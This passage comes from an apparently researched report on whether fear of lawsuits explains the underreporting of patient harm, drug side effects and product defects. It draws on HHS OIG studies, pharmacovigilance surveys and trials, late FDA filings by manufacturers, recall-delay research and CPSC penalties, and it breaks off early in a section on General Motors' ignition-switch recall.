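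Clearer definitions would also test whether staff who seem confused about what to report are in fact afraid to report it. None of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 study kept a list of events that staff had to report. OIG recommended that federal agencies create one, and in 2025 it was still asking for shared definitions of harm. If staff are truly confused, hospitals that adopt a clear list should start to record many more events, whereas staff who are afraid will probably find other reasons not to report. Until someone tries this, confusion looks like the better explanation for most of the missed events, but nobody can say how many of the rest went unreported because of fear.

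### Events that hospitals recorded but did not pass on

Failure to recognise harm matters much less once a hospital has captured an event. The companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined whether hospitals reported the 94 captured events to the authorities. Rules set by states or by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and hospitals reported five. They reported four of the nine events that CMS required but only one of the eight that states required, with two events required by both.

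HHS OIG thought confusion over the rules was a likely cause. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. This may have been an honest mistake, but it also favored the hospital, since an infection that a patient brings in does not reflect badly on it. Hospitals also had a financial reason to report infections, because CMS can cut payments to those that do not do so routinely.

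Four of the seven events that hospitals failed to report to the states involved permanent harm or contributed to a death. In one fatal case, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery, and the reviewers attributed the death to the delay. A malpractice lawyer would be very interested in a report of that event. Staff could not confirm whether they had reported it, and the inspectors counted "don't know" as not reported, so poor record-keeping may explain some of the missing reports.

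Hospitals voluntarily told outside bodies about 7 of the 79 events that they did not have to report, but this figure leaves out reports to Patient Safety Organizations, which federal law keeps confidential. Some hospitals may also have preferred to report to these organizations because plaintiffs could not easily get the reports. A hospital that shared its worst events only in this way would appear in these data to have reported none of them.

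Outside hospitals, HHS OIG has found large gaps in reporting. In September 2025 it found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that left Medicare patients with a major injury and sent them to hospital. Two years earlier it had found that agencies caring for patients at home failed to report more than half of such falls. Unclear definitions of harm can hardly explain these gaps, because such injuries are hard to mistake for the normal course of care. Fear of lawsuits might explain them, but so might fear of inspectors or of losing customers, or carelessness in filling in the form.

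## Reports of drug side effects by professionals and patients

Doctors don't report drug side effects far more completely than injuries that might be their own fault, even though a doctor who reports a side effect is usually blaming the drug rather than herself. Patients, who have no liability to fear, also report very few side effects. This suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason for underreporting.

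### How voluntary reporting works

A trial of a new drug typically includes several hundred to several thousand people, so it can easily miss a reaction that affects one user in 5,000. Once the drug is on sale, regulators rely on doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients to report the side effects they see, and in most places this reporting is voluntary. Manufacturers are legally required to report side effects, but some do so late.

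*Introducing MEDWatch* (Kessler, 1993) gives an example of what a few reports can do. Kessler then headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and MedWatch was its new reporting programme. A medical centre found high potassium levels in two intensive-care patients and suspected two liquid feeding products. Its laboratory measured about twice the potassium stated on the label, the FDA found the same fault across the manufacturer's range, and a recall followed.

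The FDA asked doctors to report only serious events, such as deaths, hospital stays and birth defects, but to report them on suspicion, without waiting for proof that a drug was the cause. Kessler thought doctors failed to report because they mistook side effects for the disease, had never acquired the habit, faced various forms and were unsure what the agency wanted. He did not list lawsuits as a reason, but he did acknowledge a legal worry, because people suing manufacturers had increasingly demanded the names of those who had filed reports. The FDA had opposed these demands in court and had won every case it joined, but a doctor could still reasonably worry about being drawn into someone else's lawsuit.

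### How much goes unreported

To estimate under-reporting, researchers search intensively for side effects in a group of patients and then check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Within that range, the share that professionals reported varied ninefold, from 2 to 18 side effects in every 100.

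The review accepted studies of any method, which probably explains some of the spread. A thorough search also finds mild and familiar reactions that a regulator may not want reported, so the 94% overstates the share of reportable events that went unreported. The figures for serious reactions are a better guide. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate fell from 95% for all side effects to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for those. In nineteen studies of specific pairings of a drug with a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

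Doctors can hardly overlook toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. It is usually an unpredictable immune response, so the prescriber is seldom at fault. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study that counted 674 cases over six years, about 4% of which were reported to the national monitoring programme. Neither failure to notice the harm nor fear of blame explains that figure well. The doctors may not have known about the programme, or may have thought a report was not worth the trouble.

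### Inman's list of reasons

In 1976 W. H. W. Inman, a British drug safety specialist, proposed a set of reasons why doctors don't report side effects. One was fear of litigation or an investigation. The others included ignorance of the rules, lethargy, complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market), diffidence (reluctance to report a mere suspicion), indifference (the belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge), guilt at having harmed a patient, the ambition to publish the case oneself and the wish to be paid. Researchers call these reasons the "seven deadly sins," although later versions contain more than seven. One later addition is insecurity, the belief that nobody can be sure which drug caused a reaction.

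The list was a theory, but it became the standard way to sort survey answers. Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues used it for a 2009 review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues updated with 65 newer studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023). The table's 2009 figures come from Aung and colleagues, whose fear category covers investigations as well as lawsuits.

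| Reason for not reporting | Share of studies, 2009 | Share of studies, 2023 | Average share of respondents, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | 95% | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 77% | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | 47% | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | 72% | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity about the cause | 67% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No reporting form available | not given | 33.8% | 37.4% |
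| Fear of a lawsuit | 24% | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | 67% | 27.7% | 23.5% |

The first two columns of figures count studies rather than missed reports, so a study in which a handful of pharmacists mentioned lawsuits counts as much as one in which most did. The last column is more informative and gives a different order. Missing forms appeared in only a third of the studies, but in those studies respondents named them about as often as ignorance.

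Even the last column covers only the studies in which a reason came up. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 19 of the 65 studies. If nobody in the other 46 had that fear, the average across all 65 would be about 6%, compared with 33% for ignorance calculated the same way. The true figure for lawsuits is probably higher than 6%, because participants in some of those 46 studies may not have been asked about it.

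It is not clear whether the fear has become more or less common. García-Abeijon and colleagues report a fall from 29 of 45 studies in the earlier review to 19 of 65 in theirs. But 29 of 45 is 64%, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% that Aung and colleagues give for the same review. The newer studies are also of limited use for understanding the fear of American lawsuits, since about two thirds come from Asia and Africa and fewer than 8% from the Americas.

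### Surveys where legal fear is common

Results vary widely between surveys. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* (Osei, Nortey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 210 Ghanaian pharmacists about what they thought caused underreporting. The most common answer was missing forms (65.7%), while 24.8% named fear of legal consequences and 24.3% named bad publicity for their pharmacy. Among the 195 pharmacists who had filed no report, 83.1% blamed missing forms for their own failure to report, and the next most common answers were that the reaction was normal for the drug and that its cause was uncertain. These explanations of their own behavior are less reliable than they look, because only 92 of the full 210 had seen a side effect in the past year, so most of the 195 had nothing to report.

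*Knowledge, attitude and practice of physicians and nurses* found that 33.6% of 107 doctors and nurses at a hospital in Cape Coast, Ghana, agreed that health workers stay silent to avoid legal issues, while 80.4% blamed a lack of training.

Legal fear was more widespread in Ethiopia. *Adverse drug reaction reporting practice and associated factors among medical doctors* (2020) found that 51.4% of 407 doctors in Addis Ababa thought legal fear affected reporting, and 52.6% of hospital staff in the northeast of the country worried about legal problems when they reported (*Health Care Professionals' Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice towards Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*). But 93.6% of the Addis Ababa doctors also believed, wrongly, that they had to be sure of the cause before reporting, and 92.4% had received no on-the-job training on the subject. Some of the fear in these surveys may come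 from ignorance of the rules, because doctors who think a report certifies what harmed the patient have more reason to fear making one than doctors who know that a suspicion is enough.

Health workers may also fear their employers. In *Physicians’ Understanding and Practices of Pharmacovigilance*, most of the doctors interviewed in a lower-middle-income country named legal liability as a reason for not reporting. One, who worked in a public hospital, described a risk to his career and said colleagues told each other about side effects but wrote nothing down. In Uganda, by contrast, only 14% of about 1,300 health workers thought reporting endangered their careers, and 68% said they would report if there were an easier method (*Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*).

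These surveys all ask about reporting in general, but Reumerman, Tichelaar and colleagues (2021), in *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, asked about particular side effects that doctors had failed to report. Students at an Amsterdam hospital searched two wards for serious or previously unknown side effects and reported 65, of which 50 were severe. They then asked the doctor in charge of each patient why he or she had not reported the side effect. The doctors answered in 56 cases and gave 146 reasons, but never mentioned litigation. The most common reasons were lack of time (52), indifference (33) and ignorance (24). Lack of time must therefore have come up in nearly every case.

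The doctors may not have wanted to admit a fear of lawsuits to medical students, but they did admit some unflattering things, including a fear of looking ridiculous, which came up five times. The main limitation is that the doctors all worked at one teaching hospital in the Netherlands, and American doctors might have answered differently. The complaint about time was realistic, since Reumerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a doctor needed 30 to 40 minutes for a single report.

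### Patients, who have nothing to fear from a lawsuit

A patient who reports a side effect admits no fault and puts no licence at risk. Regulators in some countries have accepted reports from patients for decades, and European Union law has let patients report directly since 2012, but patients rarely do. According to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023), patients supplied only 9% of all reports in 2014. Since only a small fraction of side effects are reported by anyone, very few patients reported theirs. In Israel, patients and the general public sent in only 0.2% of the 16,409 reports that the health ministry's database received between September 2014 and August 2016.

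Costa and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. They sorted the reasons using a version of Inman's list that included legal concerns and fear, and found none that fit either category. Ignorance appeared in ten studies, and complacency and lethargy in six each. Other patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, had already recovered or stopped taking the drug, or had a doctor who played down the reaction. An earlier review of 21 studies also attributed underreporting to lack of awareness and confusion about how reporting systems work, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

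The lack of answers about lawsuits is weak evidence by itself, because researchers would have had no reason to ask patients about being sued. But patients have no fear of being sued to deter them and still leave most side effects unreported, so a reporting gap of 90% or more can arise without it.

This doesn't show that fear is unimportant among doctors. Patients know less about reporting systems than professionals do, and many cannot tell a side effect from a symptom of their illness. If a hospital eliminated its doctors' ignorance about reporting, fear might become the main remaining obstacle. The comparison is also complicated on the doctors' side because some side effects involve a mistake. A doctor may prescribe penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy, or forget the blood tests that a drug requires. Aung and colleagues cite an estimate that appropriate measures could prevent 45%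 of hospital admissions for side effects in Australia. A preventable side effect isn't always the result of negligence, but a report of one could interest a malpractice lawyer.

### Trials of training and easier forms

Training and simpler forms do not change liability law. If reporting rises sharply after a hospital introduces them, something other than the law had been preventing at least the additional reports.

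The most impressive trial, reported in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras et al., 2006), divided all public-sector doctors in northern Portugal into 15 geographical clusters. Four clusters, with 1,388 doctors, were assigned to receive one-hour visits about reporting. The 5,063 doctors in the other clusters got no visit. Before the trial, doctors in the first group filed 7.6 reports a year per 1,000 doctors. The visits added about 90 more, roughly a tenfold increase, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 28 times. Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold. The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

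An hour of instruction increased reporting more than one would expect if fear of lawsuits had been the main reason doctors didn't report. But reporting was extremely low to begin with. Even after the visits, every ten doctors filed about one report a year between them, which must still have been a small fraction of the side effects they saw. We can't tell from the trial why they didn't report the rest.

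Other trials found smaller effects. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed them for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. According to the summary by Chiang, Rode and Sarkar (2025), *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, education combined with reporting forms and reminder cards tripled the reporting rate (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90) across five studies with 21,655 participants. This result doesn't show whether the education or the forms mattered more, because the programmes combined them.

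In an Israeli trial, Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*) randomly chose one of three hospitals to receive five months of lectures, posters, text messages and twice-weekly ward visits. Staff there could also write reports in paper binders on the wards, while the other two hospitals had only the health ministry's website. Over the whole study, staff at the chosen hospital filed 288 reports, 285 of them in the binders, and staff at the other two filed 48.

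Almost nobody used the website after the lectures, even though staff named the telephone and online forms as the most convenient reporting tools. The binders may have worked because they were within reach, though a cautious doctor might also have felt safer writing in one than sending a report to a ministry. The treated group included only one hospital, so local conditions could also have affected the result. Reporting there fell almost to its old level once the campaign ended. The law had not changed, so the decline looks more like forgetting or lost interest than renewed fear.

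Training might also work by reducing fear. The Amsterdam students rated how likely a report was to increase the risk of malpractice, and their median answer fell from 3 to 2 on a five-point scale after the programme. Among students who did not take part, it stayed at 3. The Portuguese visits may have reassured some doctors in the same way. If so, some of the legal fear recorded in surveys is a misunderstanding that a short lesson can correct, and those doctors did not need a new law to get them to report.

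### From side effects to one's own mistakes

A nurse who reports that she gave ten times the intended dose names herself as the cause, unlike one who reports an allergic reaction to a correct dose. Fear of lawsuits should therefore deter reports of errors more than reports of side effects, but a trial about side effects can't show how much more.

Some comparisons suggest, however, that the extra legal risk isn't the main influence on reporting. Hospital staff left 86% of harm events unreported in the 2012 federal study, slightly less than the median of 94% for side effects. If legal risk were the main influence, the hospital figure should have been higher. The comparison is rough, because many of those harm events were themselves side effects, and a nurse can report to her own hospital more easily than to a national regulator.

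Litigation ranks seventh by number of studies among the specific reasons for not reporting side effects in the 2023 update, as it does in Archer and colleagues' review of hospital incidents. The two reviews used different categories, so the match is partly coincidence. Fear as a whole ranked first in the hospital review but not in the update, which suggests that fear of the boss may increase more than fear of lawsuits when a report concerns a possible mistake.

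There is also some direct evidence that training can lead staff to report errors. In *Effectiveness of pharmacovigilance*, Varallo, Planeta and Mastroianni trained staff at a public hospital in Brazil to recognise and report harm from drugs. Staff reported no medication errors before the training and 166 afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't show how many of the staff were reporting their own errors and how many a colleague's. The difference matters because a nurse who readily reports a pharmacist's mislabelled bottle may still not report that she gave a patient too much of a drug.

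## How late companies report harm and recall products

Doctors can choose whether to report a side effect, but a manufacturer that hears of a serious one must tell the regulator, usually by a fixed deadline. Researchers can therefore measure how late companies report. Companies also pay most of the damages when a product injures someone, so fear of lawsuits should affect them at least as much as it affects a nurse.

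### The deadlines

| Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug makers | Side effects that are serious and not on the label | 15 calendar days | The company receives the report |
| Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | 30 days, or five working days in some cases | The company learns of the event |
| Car makers | Safety defects, by filing a recall | Five business days | The company knew or should have known of the defect |
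| Makers and sellers of consumer products | Possible defects and unreasonable risks | Immediately | The company has information that reasonably points to a hazard |

The drug deadline is the same under all five regulators covered in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026), though China also requires a first notice within 24 hours if a drug may have killed someone. The source for the device deadlines is RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law firm Honigman describes the rules for cars in *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, and another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), describes those for consumer products.

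For drugs and devices, the reporting period begins when somebody tells the company about an event. The company does not have to decide first whether its drug was to blame. A car maker's reporting period begins only when it knows, or should know, of a defect, and the company and the regulator can argue for years about when that was. Late reports are therefore easy to count for drugs and devices but much harder for cars, toys and bicycles.

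### Late reports about drugs and devices

Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million reports of serious, unexpected events that drug makers sent to the FDA between 2004 and June 2014. Companies sent 9.94% of them late, including reports of more than 40,000 deaths, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between reports, about 12% of reports of deaths and 9% of reports of other events were late, according to Karaca-Mandic's *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA* (2015).

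Companies reported deaths less promptly than other events, as they might if they feared lawsuits, but the difference was small. If they had reported deaths as promptly as other events, roughly 10,000 fewer reports would have been late, out of about 160,000. Karaca-Mandic suggested that companies may simply want to verify a death before they report it, but the rule requires them to report first and investigate afterwards. Her team saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months, according to Andrews (2015) in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, and almost 40,000 reports took more than six months.

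Reporting late is also a poor defence against a lawsuit. The doctor or patient who contacted the company has already given it notice, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask for that first message in discovery. The company does gain time, perhaps including a few more months of sales before the FDA changes the label. Rita Redberg, chief editor of the journal that published the study, said that no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. An understaffed safety department would therefore have had little reason to hurry.

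The true share of late reports may be higher, because companies supply the dates themselves. Andrews notes that a company can avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious or by misstating when it first learned of the event. The FDA has sent companies letters complaining about both practices.

Alexander Everhart and colleagues published a similar study of medical devices in the BMJ in 2025. They analysed 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 (13.5%) were demonstrably late. BMJ Group's release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a higher figure of more than 1.2 million, but this includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The table uses the release's counts to compare types of event.

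| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Unlike drug makers, device makers were late less often with reports of deaths than with reports of malfunctions. The rate for deaths was about half that for malfunctions, although a death is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Two thirds of the late reports concerned malfunctions, which are often near misses that leave no injured person to sue. The undated reports could change these percentages, but deaths would still have the lower rate unless a great many of the undated reports were late reports of deaths.

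Three of the 3,028 manufacturers, with 13 devices between them, also filed more than half of the late reports. A backlog or a bad procedure at a few large companies would explain this more simply than a fear of lawsuits shared by many device makers, although those three companies may have had more lawsuits to fear than most. A backlog could also explain why two thirds of the late reports arrived after more than 180 days, since a company that needed a little longer to check its facts would miss the deadline by only days or weeks.

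Reports about riskier devices were more often late. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of device, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. Manufacturers of high-risk devices are not always easier to sue, even though their devices may cause worse injuries. These devices are also more complicated, and the three slowest companies may have sold many of them. The researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late. They suggested that more active enforcement could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive.

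Both studies cover only reports that eventually arrived, so their figures would not include a company that never reported because it was afraid to create a document.

### Finding the fault

Forwarding a report costs a company very little, but a recall can cost a great deal. A company may delay a recall because its engineers have not found the fault, because repairs and refunds are expensive, or because it expects lost sales, a lower share price or lawsuits. *Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) lists the recall itself, the remedy, legal liability and damage to reputation as separate costs.

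The best evidence for slow diagnosis comes from the car industry. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, measured the time from the first report of a suspected fault to the recall at the six largest sellers of passenger cars in the United States between 2000 and 2012. Recalls took longer when the first report came from outside the company, when the fault lay with a supplier, when the fault was in the design rather than the manufacturing, and when more models were involved. Companies that had carried out more recalls were faster. An engineer would expect these results, since a customer's complaint is vaguer than a failed factory test and a supplier's part is harder to investigate than the company's own.

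Some of these results also fit other explanations. A recall that covers more models costs more, and a design flaw may be present in every car sold, which increases both the repair bill and the number of possible plaintiffs. Fear of lawsuits is a harder explanation for why companies acted more slowly on outside reports. Once a customer or a regulator has noticed the fault, a company gains less by keeping quiet, so a company delaying for fear of lawsuits should have acted faster on those reports.

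Research on toys is less informative because it measures time from the day the toy first went on sale. Hora and colleagues studied 528 toy recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. In 62% of them, nobody had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy went on sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed an injury, according to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*. Recalls for design flaws took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing flaws, and toy companies were slower than retailers.

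The researchers suggested that companies might be "delaying recalls in a bid to protect their market value," but the 750 days include the time before anyone at the company knew about the fault. Because injuries bring defects to light, one would expect harmless-looking defects to take longer to discover, even at a company that recalled every toy the day after finding a fault. *Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022) measured the time in the same way for 833 toy recalls. Where the hazard was severe, recalls came later for expensive toys, for design defects and for companies that had recalled products before. Ni and Huang found the opposite of this last result for cars, perhaps because the two studies measured different intervals.

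A company may also diagnose a defect slowly on purpose. *Before It's Too Late* combines a mathematical model of a profit-maximising manufacturer with data on car recalls. In the model, a company that would consider delaying a recall puts less effort into investigating, and even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall. Engineers at such a company could truthfully say they had not found the fault, because their managers had assigned too few people to look for it.

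### Repairs, lost sales and share prices

According to the same model, a company is more likely to consider delaying a recall when the publicity would hurt sales more, when it notices the defect early in the product's life, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of a recall. The car data supported these predictions. None of these conditions depends on lawsuits, so a manufacturer in a country without product-liability law would still have a reason to delay a recall and keep selling a profitable car.

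Researchers often use share prices to estimate the damage to a company's reputation. *The effect of slack, diversification, and time to recall* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2017), for instance, studies the fall in share prices after 135 American toy recalls. But this measure is imperfect, because share prices also reflect the repairs and lawsuits investors expect. When the drug maker Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, it lost a large source of revenue and soon faced thousands of lawsuits. Its market value fell sharply, but the fall does not show how much investors attributed to the lost revenue and how much to the lawsuits.

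Comparing companies comes closer to isolating the effect of reputation. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes an analysis of 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013 by Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and her colleagues. They found that 73% occurred in clusters, in which one company announced a recall and others soon followed. The first company's share-price penalty was up to 67% larger than the followers'. The order of announcements should not affect the cost of repairs or the merits of an injured driver's case, so the extra penalty probably reflects attention from the press and investors, unless the first recall in a cluster also tends to be the most serious.

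The researchers concluded that companies, consciously or not, time their recalls to hide them among competitors' recalls. Clusters can also form in other ways, such as when one supplier sells a faulty part to several car makers. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, so waiting for a competitor to go first would usually explain a delay of weeks rather than years.

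Some companies use the time before a recall to prepare investors and customers. Gao, Xie and colleagues studied how companies adjust their advertising before a recall to protect their share price. They write that companies often anticipate a recall months or years before announcing it. If so, the time spent looking for the fault cannot explain the whole delay.

### A recall as a confession

Omri Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that lawsuits delay recalls. A recall tells past customers that the product may have hurt them, and juries may treat it as an admission of fault. He gives the example of Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in 2001. Nobody had sued over Baycol before the recall, although its label already warned of the risk. Within a year, there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

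An invented example shows how this can discourage a recall. A company has sold one batch of a painkiller and has an equal batch left to sell when it learns that the drug causes heart attacks. Of the people who use each batch, 100 will have a heart attack, 80 because of the drug and 20 for other reasons, and each successful claim costs the company $100,000. If the company says nothing and sells both batches, it pays for the 80 victims in each, or $16 million. If it recalls the drug, the second batch hurts nobody, but all 100 people from the first batch sue and win, which costs $10 million. The recall saves the company $6 million in claims even though it prevents $8 million of harm. If buyers would pay $7 million for the second batch, the company makes more money by selling it, although the harm exceeds what the batch is worth to buyers.

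In Ben-Shahar's notation, the company recalls the product only if

V < qH[π − α(1 − π)]

where V is what buyers would pay for the remaining stock, q is the probability that the product is harmful, and H is the cost of all the injuries that its future buyers would suffer if it is. The share of those injuries that the product itself causes is π, and α is past sales as a multiple of future sales. A recall would benefit society whenever V < qHπ. The company's threshold is lower because of the term α(1 − π), which represents the extra claims that a recall invites from past customers.

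The extra claims matter more the longer a product has been on sale. If the painkiller company had already sold four batches instead of one, it would pay $40 million in claims whether or not it recalled the product. A recall brings no extra claims when every victim already knows what caused the injury (π = 1). Ben-Shahar also shows that a company facing extra claims has too little reason to investigate, because it may not act on what it learns. He concludes that the law should reduce liability after a recall.

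The main objection is that delay also increases liability. A company that keeps selling a dangerous product injures more people, and its own records may persuade a jury to add punitive damages. In 1974, the California Supreme Court similarly suggested that a company has more reason to act the longer its product stays on the market. Ben-Shahar replies that this would be true only if a recall did not increase the company's liability to past customers. He accepts that punitive damages could cancel out the benefit of waiting, but doubts that courts can reliably establish what a company knew and when. He adds that companies would wait even longer if even a prompt recall could lead to punitive damages.

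Ben-Shahar's model assumes that courts cannot verify what the company knew, which seems too pessimistic for a country with such broad discovery. The judge in the Bard case, for instance, could cite reports that had reached the company soon after it launched its filter. But somebody has to sue before a lawyer can ask for the records, and a man who has a heart attack may never suspect his painkiller. Ben-Shahar's argument is therefore most persuasive for injuries that people don't connect to the product, because the threat of punitive damages is most effective when they already blame it.

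The rule of evidence that bars plaintiffs from using a redesign to prove a defect can also cover recalls. In Ben-Shahar's model, the rule removes the distortion completely if it stops the additional claims from succeeding. In practice, it can remove only part of the distortion, because news of a recall still reaches past customers and their lawyers.

Other economists who studied this problem did not conclude that companies simply need less liability. Hua's *Product Recall and Liability* considers a rule under which a company that recalls a product is no longer liable to customers who keep it. More customers then return the product, which makes the recall more expensive and may discourage the company from starting one. Spier, of Harvard Law School, finds that manufacturers who must pay for every injury still buy back too few dangerous products, and that liability for negligently failing to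 warn customers after the sale would correct this.

### Penalties for late reporting

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods in the United States, can fine companies that knowingly fail to immediately report a hazard. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, and reports at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023.

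Daikin was one of three companies that agreed to large penalties in 2026. It agreed to pay $8.5 million over air-conditioning units that could catch fire (CPSC, *Daikin Agrees to Pay $8.5 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). Another, Johnson Health Tech Trading, agreed to pay $16.875 million over treadmills that posed a fall hazard (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). According to *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), the agency alleged that Johnson had failed to report promptly despite hundreds of incidents and dozens of injuries, and the company had already paid two penalties for similar failures. Either the earlier penalties were too small to change its behaviour, or it was not weighing penalties against lawsuits.

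The third company, Shimano, agreed to pay $11.5 million over bicycle cranksets that could come apart while someone was riding. According to the CPSC, Shimano received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 and made nine changes to the design or manufacture during that time (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, 2026). By the recall in September 2023, it had received at least 4,519 reports of cranksets separating (settlement notice, Federal Register, 2026). Shimano did not admit to a defect or to breaking the law (Mondaq, *Shimano Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle*).

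The floodgates argument explains Shimano's delay less well than it would explain a drug maker's. A cyclist whose crankset breaks knows what broke, so a recall would reveal little about the cause of the injury. But replacing cranksets that customers already owned would have been expensive, and the engineers may have thought each change would solve the problem. A quiet redesign also has a legal advantage, because it protects new customers and reduces future claims without alerting anyone who bought the old version. Ben-Shahar's model leaves out this advantage because its company can only keep selling the same product or recall it.

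Failure to report can also be a crime. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of portable air conditioners, pleaded guilty in 2025 to wilfully failing to report a defect. Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks* reports that at least 12 more fires occurred after the company sent the CPSC a false and misleading submission, and that BJ's, which sold the same machines, had paid $9 million for its own failure to report. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) puts the importer's total exposure at more than $24 million. That includes a civil penalty of about $16 million, of which the government suspended all but $100,000, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Second Corporate Plea Agreement for CPSA Reporting Violation* (2025). Without the suspended part, the total is about $8.5 million. The company also closed permanently.

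Penalties for late reporting can discourage a company that is already late from reporting a fault or recalling the product. The CPSC has said it will review every recall for late reporting, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026). A company that should have reported a fault two years ago can expect a recall to start an investigation, much as Ben-Shahar's manufacturer can expect one to start lawsuits. Even so, annual recalls rose by nearly 93% between 2021 and 2025. But a late company may also hope that nobody notices. Former CPSC staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

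### Why dates do not reveal motives

The length of a delay does not show whether engineers were puzzled by the fault, accountants were counting repair costs or lawyers were worried about a jury. The factors that predict delay rarely separate these explanations, because a fault that is hard to diagnose is often also expensive to fix and likely to bring claims. Internal company documents, such as those from General Motors about its faulty ignition switches, can show what managers were discussing at the time. But they usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong, so the recalls they cover are not a representative sample.

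Better dates would still help. *The Recall Decision Exposed* covers 2,120 recalls by 27 car makers between 2009 and 2018. For each recall, the researchers used the company's own chronology to extract when it became aware of the defect, when it decided on a recall and what happened in between. A senior official at the US car-safety regulator told them that it did not have this information in a form it could analyse. The companies wrote the chronologies knowing that the regulator would read them, and a company that wanted to look prompt could choose a late date for its first awareness.

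Researchers could use these data to compare recalls that followed injuries with recalls of similar size and technical difficulty that did not. If fear of lawsuits causes delay, companies should take longer to decide on a recall when people have already been hurt, because those people might sue. But injuries also bring pressure from regulators and the press to act quickly, so a longer delay would be fairly strong evidence of fear of lawsuits, while a shorter one would not rule it out.

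## Company documents and interviews about legal advice

General Motors took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million small cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it blamed for 13 deaths. Employees later told an investigator that they had taken no notes at some safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want notes taken. Lawyers who handle computer break-ins describe similar habits, but hospital risk managers describe growing openness. The law protects hospitals' internal discussions far better, which probably explains much of the difference.

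### General Motors' ignition switch

A driver's knee or a bump in the road could knock the ignition switch out of the "run" position, which cut power to the engine and airbags. In 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He interviewed 230 employees and reviewed 41 million documents, according to Michigan Public (2014).

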